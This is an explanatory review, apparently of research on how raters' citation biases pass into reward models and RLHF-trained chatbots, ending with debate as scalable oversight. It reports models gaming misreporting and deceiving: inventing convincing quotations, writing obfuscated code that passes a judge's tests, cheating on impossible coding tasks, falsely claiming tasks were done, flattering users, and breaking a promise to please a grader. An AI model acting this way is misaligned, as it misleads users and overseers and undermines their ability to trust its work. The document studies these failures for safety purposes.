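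People want citations on medical claims. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which one should have a citation. They chose medical sentences over every other category, between 57% and 76% of the time. This may exaggerate the demand, because Wikipedia's editors had already flagged the medical sentences as lacking a source, while most of the others had different faults, such as vague wording. Wanting a citation also doesn't mean trusting an answer more when it has one. In Li and Aral's query-by-query analysis, references significantly raised trust in the answers about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not in those about vaccines or healthcare. Each query supplied only a ninth of the data, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

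### The AI label

Another group in Li and Aral's experiment read the same text formatted as an ordinary Google result. The researchers falsely told this group that generative AI had not produced the text. These people trusted the text 0.04 points more than the group that knew it came from AI, and were 0.14 points more willing to share it.

The evidence that the label affects sharing is fairly solid, but the evidence that it affects trust is not. As a check, Li and Aral randomly reassigned participants to groups 500 times on a computer and counted how often a difference as large as the real one arose by chance. It did so 27% of the time for trust and 2.4% of the time for sharing. The gain in trust from references passed the same test, at 3%. The label's effect on trust looked significant in the main analysis, probably because that analysis did not account for each person giving nine ratings.

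The layout changed along with the label, so some of the effect on sharing may come from the familiar look of a Google result. In separate analyses of the nine queries, the label significantly lowered trust only for the answer about inflation. That answer was one of the two faulty ones and recommended measures for fighting deflation. Perhaps knowing that AI had written the text made people more alert to the mistake, which would be useful, but one such result in nine could be a coincidence.

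Like Ptaszek and Metzger's experiment, Li and Aral's suggests that AI labels change trust only slightly, if at all. A slightly lower trust rating does not show that a label protects readers from persuasion, since a reader can trust a source a little less and still adopt its conclusion. Li and Aral did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about gun control or taxes. The AI label matters even less for an RLHF rater, because both answers come from AI and a label that lowers trust in both cannot determine which one the rater prefers.

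### Votes on answers with citations

Votes between two answers resemble the data used in RLHF more closely than trust scores do. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous AI models with web search. Visitors saw the answers side by side, with clickable citations, and voted for one, declared a tie or rejected both.

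The researchers analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise contests into scores. It gives each AI model a strength, and the chance of winning depends on the difference in strength between the two. Features of the answers can then be added:

P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ·d)

s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two AI models, d is the normalised difference between their answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, and γ is the coefficient for that feature. Normalising makes features measured in different units comparable. The logistic function σ turns the total into a probability, so a total of zero gives 50%. If the models are equally strong and γ is 0.2, an answer that leads by one normalised unit has a 55% chance of winning.

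Longer answers tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.334, as did answers with more citations, with a coefficient of 0.209. To test whether citation quality mattered, Miroyan and colleagues used an AI pipeline on about 800 conversations. It split the answers into individual claims, fetched the page cited for each claim and labelled the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. With either coefficient, an answer with a one-unit lead has a 57% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

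Miroyan and colleagues point out that these results are correlational. Nobody added irrelevant citations to an answer to see whether it gained votes. A system that searches more widely may write a better answer and also pick up more stray citations, in which case visitors were rewarding the better answer. Some evidence supports this explanation. One model from the search company Perplexity won 64% of its contests when it drew on a large amount of search material and 58% with a medium amount.

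Many of the irrelevant citations were also near misses, where the source covered a related topic or the claim went slightly beyond what the page said. A visitor who skimmed such a page could reasonably have thought it supported the claim. Any mistakes the AI pipeline made in separating supporting from irrelevant citations would also pull the two coefficients closer together. The lack of a penalty for citations that contradict the claim is more worrying, because visitors who regularly opened the sources should have judged those answers more harshly. However, 800 conversations may be too few to detect such a penalty.

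Visitors did seem to react to which sites an answer cited. Answers citing technology sites, blogs or social media got slightly more votes, and those citing Wikipedia got slightly fewer. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date, for example when the question was about sports news. If they are right, visitors were reacting to the content of the answers rather than to the sources themselves.

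### When researchers vote

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same kind of contest for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. The voters in the first phase were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The platform later opened to the wider scientific community and has collected more than 20,000 votes in total. For a sample of 3,000 votes, an AI model labelled each citation by whether it supported the answer. Answers gained votes for supporting citations and lost about as many for irrelevant or contradictory ones.

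| | Miroyan and colleagues, Search Arena | Zhao and colleagues, SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Anonymous members of the public | Researchers, 102 of them trained for the task |
| Questions | Anything | Scientific literature |
| Sources | Whatever each system found on the web | The same excerpts from papers for both models |
| Coefficient for supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Coefficient for irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154, counted together with contradicting ones |
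| Coefficient for contradicting citations | Not significant | Included in the figure above |
| Coefficient for number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Coefficient for length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Expertise is the most obvious explanation. A researcher who knows a paper can often tell, without opening it, that it does not say what an answer claims. Li and Aral's experiment fits this explanation, since references raised trust more among people without a college degree and people outside the technology industry. But education alone is not enough, since the historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study took references as a reason for trust. Knowledge of the particular subject is probably what helps, and scalable oversight is meant for tasks where the judge lacks it.

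The task also differed, which could explain the positive coefficient for irrelevant citations in Search Arena. Each system in Search Arena did its own searching, so irrelevant citations could be a by-product of thorough research. SciArena rules that out because it gave both models the same excerpts, up to 30. An irrelevant citation on SciArena is more likely to mean that the model misread or misused a paper, and such a model may well write a worse answer in other respects. Researchers could then have voted against the answer without noticing the citation.

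The interface probably matters less. Zhao and colleagues removed bold text, bullet points and other decoration, which may help explain why length had less effect. But voters on both sites had access to citations, and Miroyan and colleagues found that changing the citation style had no significant effect on votes.

Expertise and the shared set of sources probably both contributed, but their effects can't be separated using the votes alone. An experiment could separate them by showing researchers and members of the public the same answers, with some citations swapped at random. Until then, SciArena is reasonable evidence that people who know a field prefer well-supported answers, but weak evidence that they check the support.

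### More citations, or more sources?

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that people's response to citations is more complicated than simply liking them. The researchers found only two collections of human votes on answers with citations that suited their purpose: SciArena, from which they took 12,249 votes, and ResearchQA, which had 169 usable comparisons by annotators who held or were studying for PhDs.

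They separated the number of citations in an answer from their diversity, meaning how evenly the citations are spread over different sources. They measured diversity with Shannon entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, where p is each source's share of the citations. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and an answer that cites one paper four times scores 0. Their regression also controlled for length, the amount of content unique to each answer, and differences between AI models, subjects and question types.

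On SciArena, a lead of one standard deviation in source diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same lead in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Researchers' preference for more sources but fewer citations is sensible, because when diversity is held constant, extra citations mostly repeat sources that the answer has already cited.

Zhao and colleagues found a slightly positive coefficient for the number of citations on the same platform. The sign changed when Hou and colleagues included diversity and the other controls, and their analysis also found no significant preference for longer answers. The sign change is a good reason for caution in interpreting the Search Arena coefficients. If visitors there also liked a variety of sources, part of their apparent preference for any citation could be a preference for broad research.

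In ResearchQA, Hou and colleagues also counted mismatches between the numbered citations in the text and the reference list, for example a "[7]" in the text when the list stops at six. An answer with one standard deviation more mismatches than its competitor did 10.1 points worse. Annotators evidently noticed when citations and references did not match, but they could see this without opening a source. The team did not measure whether the sources supported the claims. The sample was also small, and length had about twice as large an effect, at 21.4 points in favour of longer answers.

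Hou and colleagues then gave the same pairs of answers to four AI judges, all open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. The judges saw only the text and could not open the sources. On SciArena, all four preferred diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did. A lead of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5 to 7.5 percentage points with the AI judges, compared with 1.8 with the researchers. Three of the AI judges favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points, while the human votes showed no clear preference. None of the four significantly penalised mismatched references in ResearchQA.

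The team also deliberately altered the reference lists in ResearchQA, which gives firmer evidence than the correlations. Shuffling the words in titles or replacing publication years with wrong ones reduced the judges' preference for an answer by between 6 and 20 points. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer led to the right pages, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the judges. People can at least open the page to check. All four judges reacted more to wrong years in the past than to years in the future, which is odd because a future date is plainly impossible. The judges responded to how a reference looked, but not in proportion to how serious the fault was.

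### What people notice without opening a link

The other groups in the experiment by Li and Aral saw different additions to the same text, and some of these affected trust more than references did. One group saw coloured highlighting, with green where Google had found similar content elsewhere and orange where it had found content that probably differed, or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. When the researchers showed only the orange marks, trust was 0.34 points lower than when they showed both colours.

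This was the largest effect of any design they tested, and it concerned evidence. People who would not open a link to check whether a claim had support did react when a colour showed them the result. But their reaction was crude. Removing the green marks made people trust the answer much less, although it only took away signs of support for some statements and added no evidence against the others. In training, raters who reacted like this might favour an answer that left doubtful claims unmarked over one that marked them.

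Another group saw a line giving the percentage of users who had found the AI's information on the topic helpful. The percentages were random. People who saw a figure between 5% and 35% trusted the answer 0.21 points less than people who saw one between 65% and 95%. Fact checkers also rely on what others think of a source, but they leave the page to find out, while these participants accepted a number that came with the answer. A system trained to win approval could learn to supply that kind of reassurance itself.

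A last group read Google's description of how its AI search works, including its use of web results to reduce errors and its remaining weaknesses. Of all the information tested in these experiments, this comes closest to an account of how an answer was derived. It changed trust by only 0.01 points, though it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. The description was the same for every answer, so it could not help anyone tell a well-researched answer from one with links added afterwards. These experiments did not test whether people would use an honest account of how a particular answer was produced.

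Of the three kinds of provenance, evidence affects people's trust the most, but mainly through its visible features. People notice that citations exist, that a reference is missing from a list or that a sentence is orange. They mostly neglect whether citations support the claims, unless they already know the subject. Knowing that the speaker is an AI makes a small difference at best, and nothing suggests that people pay much attention to derivation.

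This makes raters easy to mislead, because any system can add a link, while finding one that supports the claim takes work and is impossible when the claim is false. Marking in orange the sentence saying that ibuprofen and ACE inhibitors do not interact might well lower trust in the bad answer by more than its seven links had raised it. But somebody would first have to read the seven pages, or build a system that supplies checked quotations from them.

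## How judges' errors pass into reward models and trained models

A rater might choose a wrong answer about ibuprofen because it includes seven links. If a developer fits a reward model to thousands of similar choices and trains a chatbot on the model's scores, the chatbot may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks.

### Fitting a score to votes

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Miroyan and colleagues used to compare whole AI systems. Here each single answer has a score, r:

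P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning the vote, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. These chances depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every answer to a question would not change them.

To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model, change its last layer so that it outputs one number, and train it on the pairs of answers that people have voted on. They adjust its weights so that the formula gives a higher probability to the votes people cast. The weights hardly change if the formula already gave the winner a 95% chance, but they change a lot if it gave the winner 10%. The finished model can score answers that nobody has voted on, based on the features they share with earlier winners.

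Random mistakes do limited damage. Suppose attentive raters prefer a right answer to a wrong one 80% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1.39 points. If a quarter of the votes came from people clicking at random, the right answer would win 72.5% of the time and its lead would shrink to 0.97. With enough votes, the reward model would still learn to score the right answer higher. But if most raters favor answers with many links, that preference recurs across the votes, and the fitting procedure treats it exactly like a preference for correct answers.

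Extra citations can make a wrong answer beat a right one. Suppose being correct adds 0.5 to an answer's score (an invented figure), and each standard deviation of extra citations adds 0.27, close to the coefficient for irrelevant citations in Search Arena. With equal numbers of citations, the right answer wins 62% of the votes. The wrong answer scores higher once its lead in citations exceeds 0.5/0.27, or about 1.9 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is three links, the seven links in the bad ibuprofen answer add 0.63 to its score. That answer then leads by 0.13 and wins 53% of the votes.

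Collecting more votes would not help. A hundred times as many votes would make the estimate of the 0.27 ten times more precise, but the wrong answer would still lead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe a further limit that no amount of data removes, which is that many different scoring rules can explain the same set of votes. If longer answers also tend to be better, it may be impossible to tell from the votes which quality people were rewarding.

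### What reward models overrate

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured how much models rely on five surface cues: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They tested four reward models and three commercial chatbots acting as judges. For each cue, a language model rewrote an answer to add the cue, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that the two versions differed in little else. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per cue.

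The reward models favoured the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. Their preference for lists roughly matched that of the human judges, but they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

The cause seems to lie partly in the votes and partly in how the reward models learned from them. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train these reward models. When only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, the figure was 54.4%, which is barely a preference. In the test pairs, where the cue was almost the only difference, people's votes went slightly against the cues on average (a correlation of −0.12 between the cue and the vote), while a strong reward model's choices clearly favoured them (+0.36).

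A reward model can therefore overrate a cue that its judges do not like when they see it in isolation. One plausible reason is that jargon in ordinary answers appears alongside other qualities, such as detail or expertise, and the reward model learned to score the jargon itself highly. Better judges would not necessarily prevent this. The human figures are rough, with 100 pairs per cue, but the gap between the two correlations is wide.

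Newer reward models have some of the same faults and a few opposite ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five in *One Bias After Another*, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark. (Daniel Fein and Max Lamparth also lead *Reward Bias Substitution*.) To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 170 words and a padded version of the correct answer of nearly 480 words. Padding should not affect whether the correct answer beats the wrong one. It helped the correct answer a great deal with an older reward model and hurt it with several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for longer answers and apparently overcorrected.

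All five reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Fein and colleagues added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. The models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the hedge was added to the correct answer. Training a chatbot on these scores would reward it for sounding certain whether or not it was.

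To test for agreement with the user, the team kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. This result is troubling because the models had identified the right answer before the suggestion was added.

### Taking a bias out again

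A developer who knows that citations add 0.27 points per standard deviation can subtract that effect from the score. In the worked example, the right answer would then lead by 0.5 again. This is an improvement, but the corrected score would not train a chatbot to find sources that support what it writes. Visitors to Search Arena rewarded supporting and irrelevant citations almost equally, so subtracting the effect of citations removes the reward for both.

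Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the training data instead. They took pairs in which neither answer had the cue, had a language model add the cue to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. The training data then included many cases in which an answer with jargon, for instance, lost. Average disagreement with the human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness. The original reward models had not favored lists or agreement more than people did, so training against those cues made the results slightly worse.

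Fein and colleagues edited the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score, rather than changing its training. They averaged the activations for padded answers and for concise ones, used the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length, and removed the part of each new activation that lay along it. This method worked for length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list of options, and lowered a benchmark score by less than one percentage point. It did not work for agreement with the user. Any edit that reduced a reward model's preference for agreeing with a mistaken user also reduced its preference for agreeing with a user who was right, or had some other drawback.

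| Cue | Altered training pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues): change in disagreement with people | Edited activations (Fein and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points | Not tested |
| Jargon | −17.1 points | Not tested |
| Length | −3.4 points | Bias reduced |
| List formatting | +4.7 points | Not tested |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 points | No edit without a trade-off |
| Hedging | Not tested | Bias reduced |

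Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on corrected scores, which subtracted points for every hundred tokens (word fragments) in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. The model also got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, although its results on a multiple-choice test held steady. The same training without the length penalty did not change confidence or accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues call the penalty's effect reward bias substitution, meaning that training raises the score through another cue when it can no longer do so through length.

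They also prove that the usual checks, which test a correction on a fixed set of answers, cannot detect the problem. A correction that removes a bias, one that moves it elsewhere and one that lowers real quality can all produce identical results on that set, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the new answers that a chatbot writes after training on the corrected score. The team surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported the evidence needed to establish success. Some of those corrections may well have worked, but a developer could not tell which ones from the publications.

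### What training adds

A reward model with a slight bias would be tolerable if chatbots reflected it only slightly. Reinforcement learning magnifies it. In the standard mathematical idealisation, the chance that the trained chatbot writes a given answer is proportional to

(its chance before training) × exp(r/β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its old behaviour. In the worked example, the bad ibuprofen answer leads by 0.13 points, and raters would choose it 53% of the time. Suppose the chatbot was equally likely to write either answer before training, and β is 0.05. It would then write the bad one 93% of the time. Training can also go beyond what raters ever saw. If nobody compared answers with twenty links, the reward model must extrapolate, and the chatbot will tend towards wherever the extrapolation is too generous.

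In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how this affects human judges, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a solution to a difficult coding problem. The solution counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

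The team trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and once with a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people check a program by running two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

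Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the arguments in the reading task, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The freelancers had three minutes for each argument and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes for each program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output was produced before or after the training.

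| | Reading, reward from verdicts on similar arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming, reward from two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Rise in judges' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |
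| Wrong outputs that judges accepted | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The models had become better at getting approval but hardly better at the tasks. Judges did worse than chance with the first reading model. They used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on earlier ones (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness does not explain their errors. The result also did not come from a few gullible people, because between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the training.

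Some of the reading model's methods depended on judges not checking sources. It invented evidence even before training, but those inventions were often irrelevant or nonsensical, whereas after training they were convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supplied what looked like quotations, with named researchers and sums in millions of dollars, and a judge wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was right. The passage was on the same screen, but judges had three minutes, and most people need about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens. The model also picked out genuine fragments that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even a judge who looked them up.

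After training, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Judges who could not follow the code ran a few tests instead, and the wrong programs now tended to pass them. In one case, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the judge's first test. The trained model's program passed all the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

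Wen and colleagues tested whether the reward was the cause by repeating the training with true correctness as the reward and having people judge outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong outputs increased far less than before. On the reading task, the arguments became unconvincing because nothing rewarded the model for a good explanation, and judges often marked themselves unsure. This control is the strongest part of the study because it shows that the misleading answers came from training on a flawed stand-in for correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

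The study is limited because it used small models from 2023 and its programming result rests on ten judges. People might also have judged much better with more time. The damage is not inevitable. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, ordinary training with a 2025 reward model did not reduce accuracy until the team added the length penalty. But they measured accuracy on trivia and multiple-choice questions and did not ask people to judge the answers, so their result does not show whether the remaining mistakes had become more convincing.

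### The errors that reviewers miss

Wen's results are relevant to the warning by Bowkis and colleagues that, when AI systems do safety research, the mistakes that survive training will be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 55 in all. If training removes exactly those 55, 40 of the remaining 45 are subtle. Reviewers who still catch each kind at the same rate will then find only about 28% of the remaining errors, and may overestimate how much the system has improved.

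In this benign version, training filters out errors without creating any. Wen and colleagues found a worse result, in which the trained models made about as many errors as before but made them more convincing. Which version applies to a given system probably depends on whether being right is an easier way to get approval than seeming right. A capable chatbot can easily answer the ibuprofen question correctly, but on a question at the edge of its ability, it may only be able to give an answer that seems right.

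Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why people might miss an AI system's mistakes. Some are mistakes no person would make, such as giving a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the system being tested, so reviewers don't look for them. AI systems also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. And systems trained on the same reward model inherit the same biases, so ten papers by ten AI systems may share one error but look like independent confirmations.

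People make undetected errors too, and science usually corrects them eventually, because later experiments fail or a machine does not work. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for most fields but doubt it for AI safety, where the failed experiment might be the release of a dangerous system. They have no experiment of their own, and the evidence they cite on current systems is mixed. One recent model tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and another falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of attempts. These rates are high, but the paper acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. That researchers can count them so readily suggests training has not yet left only the errors people can't see.

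### Agreement as a route to approval

Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, is the best-known case of judges' preferences passing into a trained model. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) showed that reward models often prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that is correct, as Fein and colleagues recount. Sharma's team also tested whether sycophantic answers mislead people, but Wen and colleagues point out that the researchers had instructed the model to deceive, so those tests don't show what a model learns from ordinary training.

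*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to the votes themselves rather than to a fault in how developers turn votes into scores. In its analysis, the amplification appears even with unlimited votes and perfect optimisation. The paper also derives a correction to the reward, though only in theory. Measurements by Bharadwaj and colleagues partly support this account. Their reward models favoured agreeable answers about as often as people did, but favoured jargon and vagueness much more often than people did.

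In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days it began withdrawing the update because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In a passage that 9to5Mac quoted, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

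OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with several other changes, including better use of the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company published no figures that would let outsiders separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

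When OpenAI reviewed the update, automated tests looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, while some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt "slightly off". OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when the metrics look good.

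The trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on the same kind of judgement that had helped cause it. If users' approval both trains the model and decides whether it is ready, an error in their judgement can get through both steps. Experienced testers who talked to the model at length noticed something that many quick ratings had missed. Users also give a thumbs-up before anyone knows how the advice turned out, and they might rate the same answer differently after acting on it.

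This failure was unusually visible, and OpenAI reversed it within a week. Flattery is easy to recognise once millions of people see it and compare their experiences. A false claim about drug interactions, written confidently and with seven links, would not cause a similar outcry.

### When a model works out what its grader wants

A chatbot can learn to please its judges without having any concept of a judge. If answers with links score well, training makes links more likely, and the chatbot doesn't need to represent why. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a more deliberate kind of reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader in their work is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, not a person.

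A model that puts the grader first is hard to spot, because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Researchers at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then does what it was taught the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader first.

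They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of capability training, without the safety training a released product would have. In one test, the model had made a promise to a supervisor and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests of style, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

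In a separate experiment with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, training the model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. The late o3 version sometimes stated its reasoning openly. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one after noticing a line of data suggesting that the grader wanted it. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript for its clarity, so it does not indicate how common such behaviour is.

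These experiments did not test whether human raters are easier or harder to predict than an automated grader. But a model that reasons about its grader could exploit a judge's weakness without finding it through trial and error. In Wen's experiments, the programming model needed thousands of training problems to arrive at code that passes simple tests. A model trained on text about how raters work, including research on their habits, might try extra links or a confident tone from the start. It would also do well on tests of good behaviour for as long as it predicted that the graders of those tests reward good behaviour.

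### Persuasion and false claims

The more persuasive a system is, the more it can gain by influencing its judges. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with either an AI or a person, without knowing which, and then rated it again.

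The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had each done about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further. Coaching that let the debaters practise against the AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and an AI by about 21p.

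The AI's advantage apparently came from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

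False claims seem to persuade people as well as true ones, though persuasion does not seem to depend on them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

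These are correlations, and there are only 13 groups. The comparison between 89% and 75% is especially weak evidence, because a persuader who makes more claims usually also makes a larger number of accurate ones. The experiments also measured opinions on policy, where there is often no right answer, and participants were not rewarded for detecting errors. Wen's judges were rewarded for this, but still accepted most of the trained reading models' wrong answers.

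If raters respond in the same way, training on their approval would push a system to make more claims but do little to make them true. An honest system could still do well, since true claims persuade too. But when a system runs out of true claims for its side, as it eventually must when defending the wrong answer about ibuprofen, the raters' reactions would not stop it from inventing more.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This makes the effect somewhat less worrying for elections, but it does little to protect training, because a rater's judgment counts as soon as it is given. The result for the slowed-down AI is more useful because it suggests that length limits, like the short statements in Irving and colleagues' debate design, would reduce this kind of advantage. A debate would also add an equally fast opponent, which these conversations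 lacked.

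## Why debate might work without trusting the speaker, and how it can fail

A judge can learn from a debate about ibuprofen while regarding both debaters as partisans, much as a juror can learn from a cross-examination while distrusting both barristers. This seems to suit judges who rarely check sources, because an opposing debater that can read seven pages in seconds opens the links for them. The judge still has to rule when the debaters disagree about what they found, and much of the theory of debate is about making that decision small enough for a person to get right.

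### Splitting a claim until a person can check it

Researchers usually call the debaters Alice, who defends a claim, and Bob, who attacks it. In a recursive debate, Alice breaks her claim into parts that together would establish it, Bob picks the part he thinks is weakest, and Alice breaks that part up in the same way. They continue until their disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle directly.

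Suppose Alice claims that someone on an ACE inhibitor can take ibuprofen without asking anyone. She supports this with three claims: the two drugs act on different enzymes, ibuprofen does not strain the kidneys, and no health authority warns about the combination. The judge can see that her conclusion follows if all three are true. Bob disputes the third, and the rest of the debate is only about that. Alice lists the official pages on ibuprofen and says none of them has a warning. Bob quotes a line from one page advising people on blood-pressure tablets to speak to a pharmacist first. The judge opens the page and finds the line, so Alice loses the whole debate without the judge having to learn any pharmacology.

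*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process for software. One AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a shared library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. A person can check the version quickly without reading the rest of the code. In both examples, the last question is about provenance, and the judge has to look something up to answer it.

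Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. If every claim splits into two and the splitting goes 20 levels deep, the full argument has about a million smallest steps, and the judge rules on only one of them. Alice cannot get away with a false step that Bob can find, because he will steer the debate to it.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the original debate rules with human debaters and judges, and the dishonest debaters soon found tricks. They avoided precise answers, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and objections. They also used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy is cross-examination, in which the opponent can later question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy does not know how the debate has gone since, so it cannot adjust its meaning to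 fit.

### What the theorems prove

The case for debate rests partly on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with modest computing power can get the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE by judging a debate. A computer could solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, though it might take an extremely long time. Barnes and Christiano extended the result to a class called NEXP by adding cross-examination. This means honesty would be the winning strategy whenever the right answer has a supporting argument that a person could check at any step, even if the whole argument is too long for anyone to read.

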